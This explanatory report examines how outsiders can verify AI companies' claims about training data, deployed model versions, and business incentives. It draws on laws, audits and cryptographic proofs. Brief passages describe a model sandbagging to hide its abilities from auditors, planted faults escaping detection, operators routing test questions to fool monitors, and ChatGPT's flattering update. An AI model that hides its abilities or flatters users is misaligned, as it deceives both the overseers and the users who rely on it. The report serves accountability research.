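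A less demanding option is to train the model inside a sealed area of a chip, which signs a statement of the code it ran and the data it received. The auditor then has to trust the chip's maker. Shen and colleagues also list this option as a subject for research, because current training is hard to fit into a sealed area.

None of these would settle the novelist's case alone. Shen and colleagues note that hashes match only for exact copies, so a commitment to a dataset doesn't show whether it contains a lightly edited copy of her novel. A company could also launder data by training one model on pirated books, having it write millions of stories, and training a second model on the stories alone. Even a perfect proof of the second model's training data would list none of the books. The record therefore has to identify the model that wrote any synthetic data, and the data that model was trained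 on.

### California's law and one company's answer

Lawmakers have asked for much less. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to post a summary of the training data on their websites. The text of the law, available from Counsel Stack, lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal material. Shen and colleagues trace how pressure from industry weakened the requirement as the bill moved through the legislature. "A description" of the data became "a high-level summary", and exact counts became ranges.

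OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It lists data sources "including publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to ...", as well as material from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. The table compares some of the summary's statements with what a regulator could establish from outside the company.

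| Topic in the law | OpenAI's statement | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Broad categories, with no names | Whether partnerships that the company has announced exist, but not which sites or books it used |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | Whether the order of magnitude is plausible for all systems together |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | Nothing, since the statement fits any amount |
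| Personal information | Steps to reduce it, though some data may include it | Whether the models reveal personal details, but not how much the company removed |
| Synthetic data | Used in development | Very little without internal records |
| Dates | Collection since about 2018, first use in 2021 | Whether the dates agree with the company's publications |

The law requires developers to say whether their datasets include copyrighted data, but a statement that they "may" include it is true whatever the datasets contain. A developer with something to hide can make that statement as easily as one without, so it leaves *q* at 1 in the earlier calculation. Google, in a statement quoted by Shen and colleagues, also uses "may" for copyrighted material but says outright that some datasets include personal or consumer information.

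The dates are the easiest part to check. OpenAI reports that it first used its datasets for development in 2021, but in 2020 it had already published a paper on GPT-3, a model trained on web pages and books. The company may mean only the datasets behind systems that the law covers. A regulator could ask whether it does, and the answer would be more informative than the original statement.

California's AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. It would probably be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the penalty is up to 2,500 dollars per violation, according to Shen and colleagues. Copyright damages can be far higher, so a developer may reasonably prefer a vague summary to a precise one that helps someone sue. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the state's Justice Department has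 requested money to monitor and enforce the requirement. Anthropic's filing is the most detailed of those Shen and colleagues compared, though they consider none specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's AI training data law on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague. The next day it posted a short summary of its training data. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found the trade-secret claim too abstract because xAI never alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on compelled speech, but suspending a law requires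 a stronger case.

The company appealed, and the appeals court heard argument on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision ten days later, so the law remains in force. Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad decision for xAI might also undo transparency laws that cover more than training data. The company's argument has some force on one point, since a summary vague enough to protect every secret is of little use to consumers, and California defends the law partly by stressing how little it demands.

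### The European summaries

The EU also requires a public summary of training data, but it prescribes the form. Since August 2025, anyone releasing a general-purpose model in the EU has had to complete a European Commission template, which the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The template has sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, and for how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. It requires less detail about licensed data, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. Free open-source models are exempt from some of the EU's other documentation duties, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), but their developers must still publish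 this summary.

Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026. Their group, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had found 39 by early August, just after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by the start of December. The lab believes another 46 models should have a summary, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but describes that count as preliminary.

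The researchers grade each summary on 242 points, for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Of the 64 summaries graded by December, only six received an A or A+ for transparency. All six came from smaller European developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, and several of these developers also publish their data. Every graded model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received a C or C+ for transparency. For usefulness, Google's models received a C and the other three companies' models received a D+.

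These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. The graders can't see the data behind a closed model, so a detailed and well-organised form could score highly even if its contents were false.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the summary template has a place for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version. The archive comes out in dated editions that anyone can search. If the novelist knew which edition the developer started from, she could check whether it included her website, but she still wouldn't know whether the developer had filtered it out.

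Some entries give outsiders something to check. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, and states that "where appropriate" it obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. The owner can look in her server's log, which Anthropic does not control, to see when ClaudeBot came and whether it took pages she had closed to it. But "where appropriate" leaves the company some room to justify a violation, and she would not recognise a crawler that used another name. Mistral, the French developer, had not named its crawlers when the lab checked in August.

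It is often unclear which model a summary describes. Google issued a single document for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones that showed differences between models in the same family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, applies its description of the types and quantities of data to that model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI was therefore presumably describing the training data of some models it had not yet finished.

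## Whether the system described is the system in use

OpenAI's document about unfinished models is an extreme case of a common problem. Published code, a safety report or an audit covers one version of a system, and the public may be using another. An operator can exploit this by changing a model after the auditor leaves, as the bank did in the earlier calculation. The mismatch can also arise innocently, when an operator improves its product and doesn't update the paperwork.

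To rule this out, outsiders need a *chain of custody*, an unbroken link that they can check between the system someone tested and the one in use. Police keep one for physical evidence so that a court can be sure the knife shown at trial is the one found at the scene.

### Following X's code upstream

A decision often depends on several systems. In the loan example, the outdated debt record went from a lender to the credit agency and then to the bank's model, and the bank's own records cover only the last step. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, argued that records should cover the whole *decision pipeline*, meaning the chain of inputs behind a decision, the decision itself and its later effects. They recognised that such records would be hard to trust, because the organisations keeping them may be held liable for what the records show.

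Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, tried to trace such a chain through the software that chooses posts for the social network X. X published much of this software in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Elon Musk, who owns X, said anyone interested would be able to determine, "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

The release contains about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer started with the code that assembles the visible timeline and worked backwards. For each decision they found the component that makes it, then the data that component uses, then whatever produces the data. They stopped when there was nothing further to trace within the release or when they reached something the release doesn't contain. They call the second case a dead-end, and they found 13 of them.

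At each step they also checked whether the current timeline software can reach the component. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 release these boosts have either been removed or remain only in code that no longer runs. The leftover code refers to 36 settings that the release doesn't define. These settings look the same as dead-ends, so an auditor who skipped this check could have accused X of still applying boosts it had dropped.

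Bekavac and Mayer graded each component by how much an outsider can learn about it. The last column counts the dead-ends at each grade.

| Grade | What an auditor can learn | Example | Dead-ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | How the component behaves | The formula that scales an account's reputation to a score from 0 to 100 | 0 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | What the code does, but not how strongly | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, which is 0.75 unless X has changed it | 3 |
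| III. Interface only | That another service makes a decision, and which signals it returns | The component that attaches an AI model's labels to each post | 6 |
| IV. Opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which can reach timelines by extra routes | 4 |

The most important decisions are in the lower grades. A model that is not in the release predicts how likely the viewer is to like a post, reply to it, and so on. To rank the post, the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. X published 30 such weights, all with a default value of zero. Those values would give every post a score of zero, so X is very unlikely to use them. An outsider can see which reactions X predicts but not how each one affects a post's score.

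The 2025 update made the system harder to inspect by adding Grok, X's own large language model. In 2023 X used smaller classifiers to judge whether posts were safe, and it published their design but not their weights. Now Grok can label a post as spam, violent or low quality, among other things. The release includes four filters that remove posts with certain labels, but not Grok's instructions or the definitions of the labels, so outsiders can't tell what makes Grok label a post as spam. The labels are also switched off by default in the published code, and outsiders can't see whether X has switched them on.

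Even if X published Grok's instructions and weights, an auditor would also need the labels themselves, which X generates once and stores. A language model can label the same post differently on a second run, so rerunning Grok might not reproduce the label that X acted on.

Bekavac and Mayer stress that their findings are about the released code. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has had only two substantive updates since it first appeared. In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten version. The researchers did not analyse it, because they had already begun and X's help pages still pointed to the old one. Their audit could therefore be entirely accurate and still describe software that X has replaced. It is useful in practice because a regulator, or a researcher with legal access, can ask for the missing item behind each dead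 end.

### One name, many models

Most AI companies publish no code for the systems they serve, only a name and a report. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) asked whether outsiders can connect these to the system in use. They call a change silent if it affects how a system behaves and the operator doesn't both disclose it and tie it to a named version and a date. The change could be to the model, its standing instructions or a filter.

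Nine companies that serve their own models scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 per cent, on 29 questions. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One author did all the scoring and the other checked the evidence afterwards, so small differences between companies mean little. The assessment also covered seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock, which serve models made by others.

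None of the nine companies lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety report. Seven of them publish safety measurements, so a lack of testing doesn't explain this.

A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Programmers have used the name "deepseek-chat" to request a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the model behind that name changed across ten documented releases. A researcher who tested "deepseek-chat" at the start of that period and a customer who used it at the end would have used different models under the same name. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes, but a customer's program would have kept running with no sign of them.

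Such a name is an *alias*, which the company can reassign to a new model at any time. A *snapshot* name is supposed to stay with one version. All nine companies offer dated or numbered names, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently stands for. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

A snapshot name helps match a system to its safety report only if the report uses the same name. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but programmers request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested. Anthropic comes closest to specifying this, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it tested the final released snapshot. But some of the report's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, some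 without safeguards. When an interface returns a snapshot name with an answer, the name is only text added by the company's computers, so it doesn't prove which version produced the answer.

The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. By default, Microsoft adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface doesn't have. Hosts may also round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, which can change its answers. Only one of the seven discloses this for each model. Test results from one host therefore may not hold on another. The model can be retested on each host, though some companies' terms restrict this.

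### A label and a hash

The software that companies use to release AI systems could in theory maintain a chain of custody for them. *From Traceability to Justifiability* surveys 47 such platforms, 20 that release ordinary software and 27 that serve models or agents. The survey was prompted by one failure, in which a company approved a release based on fourteen test records that all left the identity of the tested system blank.

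The survey distinguishes a label from a hash. A label such as "Version 12" identifies a system only as long as everyone keeps to the convention, whereas a hash changes automatically whenever the files do. On 16 of the 27 AI platforms, the standard record gives a numbered version to all or most of what determines a system's behaviour, including the model, its instructions, its tools and its settings. None of the 47 has a standard record that contains a hash of all this.

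Parts of a system can change while its version number stays the same. Google's Vertex AI keeps unalterable revisions of an agent, but they store the addresses of some files instead of their contents, so those files could change. On Vercel, a team can change which model answers without creating a new version. Ollama comes closer to hashing the whole system. Its hash covers the weights, the standing instructions and some settings, but not the server's configuration.

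Rashid Azarang, an independent researcher, wrote the survey alone and used AI to grade the platforms' documentation twice. The second round was done without access to the first results, and it also turned up no platform that records such a hash by default. The grades reflect documented behavior, which may differ from what the platforms do. One counterexample would refute the result, and Azarang expects new standards to make it out of date.

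Azarang also examined 15 public software projects that had adopted signed records of how they build their releases. An outsider could check the records against the releases of only seven projects, and in five of those the records matched the files completely. The larger problem was that the other eight had published nothing in their releases to compare the records with.

### Hashing the whole system

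A hash of the weights would miss many of the changes described so far. If the bank tells its agent to favour existing customers, the agent behaves differently with the same weights. The operator therefore has to hash the instructions, filters, tool definitions and settings as well. It can list all these hashes in one file, called a manifest, and hash the manifest, so that the auditor needs to keep only that final hash.

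Some items, such as the server's address, have to differ between the test and the live system, so Azarang requires the operator to declare beforehand which items must match and which may vary. The auditor should read that declaration closely, because a bank could put its loan cut-off among the items that may vary. A manifest also can't cover systems that belong to someone else. If the agent consults a credit agency, the agency can change its data without affecting the bank's hash.

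Hashing is already practical. The host Replicate identifies every deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, so Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other hosts choose not to do this. They say an evaluator can use the hash to verify later that nothing has changed, but this works only if the evaluator trusts Replicate. A customer who receives only answers can't compute the hash of a file on someone else's computer, so a dishonest host could replace the model and keep displaying the old hash.

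### Signed statements from the chip

To avoid relying on the host, the customer can get the hash from the hardware, using the kind of sealed area on a chip suggested earlier for training, known as a *trusted execution environment*. The process, *attestation*, works as follows:

1. The operator loads its software into the sealed area. The chip encrypts the memory there, so even the computer's owner can't read it.
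2. The chip hashes the software as it loads.
3. The chip signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. Before sending any data, the customer's program checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the auditor approved.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement on recent AI chips, where the main processor and the graphics processor each supply a signed report. The weights are usually too large to include in the software, so a system described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) includes their expected hashes instead. When the system starts, it checks the downloaded weights against these hashes and loads only those that match, so the chip's signature on the software also covers the model.

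An operator can extend this to single answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the sealed area signs a statement linking the hash of the weights to the inputs, the standing instructions and the output. A regulator who holds those items can recompute the hashes and check them against the statement.

Sealed computing slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Yet customers of the largest services can't use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon rent out sealed computing but don't offer it through their model interfaces, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such option. The paper estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required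 it.

Someone who stole the chip manufacturer's keys or found a flaw in the chip could forge a report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the list of approved hashes, which must be kept up to date.

Attestation can also miss some settings, because the chip hashes the software when it loads and these settings arrive later. X, for example, sets its ranking weights while the system runs. Attestation could show that X uses the published code, but outsiders would still not know the weights.

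### Proving that a model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in a chip. Proving a training run this way, as the last section described, is far too slow for large models, but proving a single answer takes much less work. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. For each answer, it then proves that those weights produce that answer from the request.

The proof turns the model's calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If a checker tests an equation at one of *N* points chosen at random, a false equation passes with a probability of at most *d*/*N*. Since *N* can be extremely large, the checker can run a few quick tests instead of repeating billions of steps.

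Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system of this type. The company wants users to be able to tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has tampered with the answer. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the company has released the code and calls the work "intermediate progress".

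The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. According to *Sable* (2026), FlashProve needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight the model uses. For a model that uses 20 billion weights on each token, this is about 11 seconds per thousand tokens on one high-end processor. *Sable* gives a figure of 30.2 trillionths for zkLLM, a 2024 system, although faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token.

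A provider wouldn't have to prove every answer. A regulator could pick one in a thousand at random, after the provider has sent it, and demand a proof. If a proof takes 100 times as much computing as the answer, this adds about 10 per cent to the provider's computing. If the provider has used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its answers, the chance that 300 such checks all miss the substitution is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, though a single substituted answer would almost certainly go undetected. The regulator would need 300,000 answers to choose from, which a large service produces very quickly.

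*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises a technical objection to systems such as FlashProve. They prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas real servers use decimals and round them. When two words are almost equally likely, the two versions may choose different ones. If they do, an honest provider can't prove its own answer.

Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking random parts of the real calculation and allowing for rounding. But with the default settings, this would let a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and always pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 checks instead of 315 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. The system is also slow so far, taking 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

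Customers who can accept weaker evidence have a much faster option. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals a few that the customer selects. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on Llama-2-7B. But the customer sees some of the weights, which a company with a secret model may not accept.

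### Detecting a change from outside

All these remedies need the operator's cooperation. Without it, an outsider can still compare a model's answers over time. Suppose a model is asked the same question 200 times in March and 200 times in September, and the share of "yes" answers rises from 50 to 70 per cent. Chance alone would typically move the share by about 5 points, so something has almost certainly changed. Questions that split the model's answers almost evenly work best, because even a slight change in the weights can shift the share.

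More elaborate tests compare whole passages of text. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, describes several. Most need either sample answers from the genuine model or a copy of it. A customer can check a reseller against answers collected from the original developer's interface, but nobody outside the company can collect answers from a version that the developer tested internally and never released.

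An investigator who tests a model daily, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, should expect three or four false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this with *e-values*, scores whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. The investigator multiplies the scores from successive tests into a running product. If the model never changes, the chance that this product ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however often she tests.

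These methods can be cheap, but even a small cost can end a monitoring project. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost five dollars a day. Identifying a model from its answers is also less reliable than examining its weights, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

An alarm shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether a new model, a new instruction or a different filter caused the change. The absence of an alarm proves less, because an operator that recognises the test questions could send them to the old model, much as Meta's staff cleaned up the results of searches that regulators were likely to run.

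### Identical but unsafe

Even a perfect proof of identity shows only that the tested system and the live one are the same. In the British sandbagging exercise, the auditors declared only one model, Cedar, fit for use, and it was hiding its abilities. If its developer had then released Cedar with a matching hash, a signature from the chip and a proof for every answer, all three would have been valid, but customers would have received a model whose abilities the auditors had misjudged.

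An auditor can use the earlier formula to calculate how much her confidence should rise when she has proof that the system tested is the one in use. Suppose an unsound system has a 0.3 chance of passing because the operator shows her a different one, and an independent 0.1 chance of passing the tests itself. Its total chance of passing, *q*, is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.37. If she starts with 0.7 confidence that the system is sound, a clean result raises that to 0.86. Proof of identity rules out a substituted system, which lowers *q* to 0.1 and raises her confidence after a clean result to 0.96.

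In the hardest group of models with planted faults, 78 per cent escaped detection. If the tests are that weak, the same proof raises her confidence only from 0.73 to 0.75. Proof of identity is therefore most useful where the tests are already good, as they can be for a loan model with a narrow task.

A failed match doesn't prove that anything is wrong, either. Repairing a security flaw changes a system's hash just as sabotage would, and an operator that had to repeat every test after every repair might put repairs off. Abraham and Bucknall suggest sorting changes by their effects. A marked shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require new safety tests, while a smaller drift in its answers to a fixed set of questions would require new documentation. The operator would also have to report, within a set period, any change to parts such as filters and instructions. Their proposed thresholds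 are only illustrative. They also expect that companies will keep behaviour steady on the chosen questions while it drifts elsewhere. Rotating the questions or keeping some of them secret would reduce this but not prevent it.

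## What can be known about the business model

An auditor may be able to prove that the system she tested is the one in use without knowing whose interests it serves. The 2019 guidelines address this only narrowly, through questions about why an organisation uses an AI system, which design choices it made, and how far the system shapes the organisation's decisions.

Outsiders can sometimes check how much a decision depends on a model. A bank may state that its model only advises loan officers, but if the officers follow the advice in 995 cases out of 1,000, the model is in effect making the decisions. A count of overruled recommendations would show this. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court similarly held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The reason for using a system is harder to establish,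 because managers who cited consistency in a memo may mainly have wanted to cut staff.

In everyday use, "business model" means more than this narrow definition. People want to know who pays, what the operator is trying to maximise, whose products the system favours, and whose AI model it runs on. The definition covers some of these questions, since favouring a paying partner is a design choice, but an operator could easily satisfy it without mentioning money.

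### A recommendation that someone paid for

Suppose a shopping assistant ranks vacuum cleaners with this formula, in which every number lies between 0 and 1:

score = 0.6 × fit + 0.4 × seller rating

"Fit" measures how well a product matches the customer's request, and the seller rating is the operator's own assessment of the shop.

| Product | Fit | Seller rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
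| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The assistant recommends B. A perfect technical log would contain the request, the formula and all these numbers, and an auditor who repeated the calculation would get the same result. But B's seller had a rating of only 0.50 until it agreed to pay the operator a 10 per cent commission. With the old rating, B would have scored 0.68 and the assistant would have recommended A. The customer has therefore received an advertisement without knowing it, even though every entry in the log is true.

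Hashes of the settings would show that the rating had changed, but not why. To find out why, the auditor needs the contract with the seller, records of the payments, and a record of who raised the rating and on what grounds. This is the link to purpose that Kroll asks for, applied to a commercial decision.

The operator could also build the preference into the model by training it on examples that praise a partner's products. The log would then contain no rating to question. The preference could even arise without anyone intending it. An operator might repeatedly test two versions of the assistant on its customers and keep whichever earns more commission. After enough rounds, the assistant could favour the sellers that pay most. In that case, the most useful record would be the measure the operator used to choose between versions.

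Such measures can have unwelcome effects. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and that early testers had seemed to like the update. Users noticed the flattery within days, but only OpenAI could explain the cause.

Paid preference is easier to investigate in one respect, because the sellers know their own terms. An investigator could offer the same vacuum cleaner through two similar shops, only one of which pays commission. If the paying shop consistently ranks higher, the result resembles the incoherent pairs that expose a lying bouncer. She could also ask sellers for their invoices, which the operator doesn't control.

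The European Commission combined both kinds of evidence when it investigated whether Google's search engine favoured the company's own shopping service. It collected internal documents and the results of about 1.7 billion searches, and in 2017 it fined Google 2.42 billion euros. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Few investigators could assemble that much evidence, and the Commission took about seven years to reach its decision.

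### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence the answers' content. Anthropic announced that it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising.

According to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's finances, the company's advertising revenue has risen from an annual rate of 2 billion dollars to 3 billion, about 6 per cent of its total revenue. If the higher rate reflects the weeks before Christmas, when retailers advertise heavily, it overstates a full year's revenue. Advertising may matter more to OpenAI as its other sales slow down. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) covers that slowdown. A company spokesman quoted in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening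 Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) replied that advertising "is scaling rapidly".

Anyone can check whether an advertisement in ChatGPT has a label, but it is much harder to test the promise that advertisements don't influence the answers. An investigator could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts that show advertisements and from paid accounts that don't. If an advertiser's product appeared in 20 per cent of answers without advertisements and 25 per cent of answers with them, the investigator would need about 1,100 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test.

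Even a clear difference might have an innocent cause, since free and paid accounts may use different models. Finding no difference is also weak evidence, because if the company had trained its models to favour advertisers, free and paid users would receive the same slanted answers.

Payments can also affect a recommendation that isn't an advertisement. When OpenAI launched a checkout feature in ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee for each sale. The company said its product results were unsponsored and didn't favour items sold through the checkout. But it disclosed that when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they offered the checkout. Shoppers who read the disclosure could learn that offering the checkout affected a merchant's ranking, but not by how much.

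For several years, EU consumer law has required online services to disclose any payment for a higher place in search results. It is less clear how this applies when a chatbot praises one product within a paragraph, where there is no ranked list and perhaps no identifiable payment for that sentence.

### The model underneath

Many AI products run on a model that another company built. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user soon found an identifier referring to Kimi in the product's traffic. Cursor confirmed the origin, said most of the computing power had gone into its own further training, and admitted that it should have named the base model at the start. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model with permission.

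Cursor had a right to use the model, but its customers had reasons to want to know about it. Faults in a base model can survive further training, and some customers have rules about Chinese software. They found out from a leftover label that Cursor could easily have changed.

A product can also depend on its suppliers' willingness to keep supplying it. Cursor offers OpenAI's models as well, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI decided to stop supplying them, then reversed the decision. A customer who doesn't know which companies supply a product can't plan for that risk.

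Sometimes the operator knows too little to answer questions. The Netherlands Court of Auditors found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them, and that one minister referred questions about quality to the supplier. An investigator who asked such a ministry for records would mainly find that it hadn't required the supplier to provide any.

### What companies disclose

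The best-known attempt to measure what AI companies disclose is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about how it built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company gets one point for each question on which it has published enough information.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
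|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven of the companies, and the researchers for the other six |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) relied on what companies had already made public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked companies to write their own reports, and the average score rose by 21 points. In those reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which accounted for much of the rise.

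The fall in scores in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), is harder to interpret. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and several others became stricter. For example, a company can no longer earn a point for saying that its language model can generate text. Fewer companies also took part. The published scores work out to an average of 54 points for the seven companies that wrote their own reports and 25 for the other six. Companies that volunteer are probably more open to begin with, but writing a report also gives them a chance to publish something new.

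The drop from 58 to 41 therefore doesn't show that companies became that much more secretive, though some did withdraw information. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which seems too much for the new questions alone to explain.

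Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and earned 15 per cent of the available points in that category. They earned 25 per cent for data on how people use their models, 26 per cent for computing power, and 29 per cent for the effects of their models on the world. Only seven of the 13 disclosed which other models theirs derived from. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, and only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models had cost to build. IBM estimated that one small model had cost 10 million dollars.

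A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell their models mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. The groups are small, and Amazon, which sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39. But the explanation is plausible, since a person with a free chatbot account has little power to demand information.

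None of the 100 questions is about advertising, paid placement or revenue, so the operator of the shopping assistant could score 100 without disclosing its commissions.

Like the Dublin lab's grades for summaries of training data, the index measures how much companies disclose, not whether what they disclose is true. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, but they were judging only whether a company had disclosed enough. A company can earn some points without supplying the information. It may get one for explaining that a supplier holds the information, or that a contract forbids disclosing it. This is fair to the company, which can't publish what it doesn't have, but the public still doesn't get the information.

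Despite these faults, the index is useful. A journalist or a former employee can contradict a specific published figure. IBM's 95 points also make it harder for other companies to argue that such disclosure is impossible.

### Contracts that discourage testing

A company's terms of service may prohibit outsiders from testing its statements. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers in their sample restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside evaluation. Cohere's terms forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI contain broader restrictions on competing products, which a company could interpret to include benchmarking.

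The figure of six therefore includes one explicit ban and five ambiguous clauses. A university that publishes test results isn't obviously competing with anyone. Still, an ambiguous clause may deter a researcher who has no lawyer, because a company can close her account without going to court.

Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to its models in 2025, and Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. However, Anthropic told *Wired* at the time that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. The case shows that companies enforce these clauses against rivals, but it is weak evidence that they use them to stop independent testing.

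A provider can disclose a lot and still have restrictive terms. Cohere received the highest percentage score of the nine providers for disclosing versions and changes, although it has the most explicit ban on benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall call the general situation "transparency without verifiability". They propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period. Researchers should give this notice after the test, so that the company can't prepare for it as Meta's staff did for the regulators' searches.

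### Seventy billion dollars or fifty

Even a question as simple as how much a company sells can have several correct answers. In September 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was 70 billion dollars, and in October they corrected this to about 50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to how AI companies count sales through partners.

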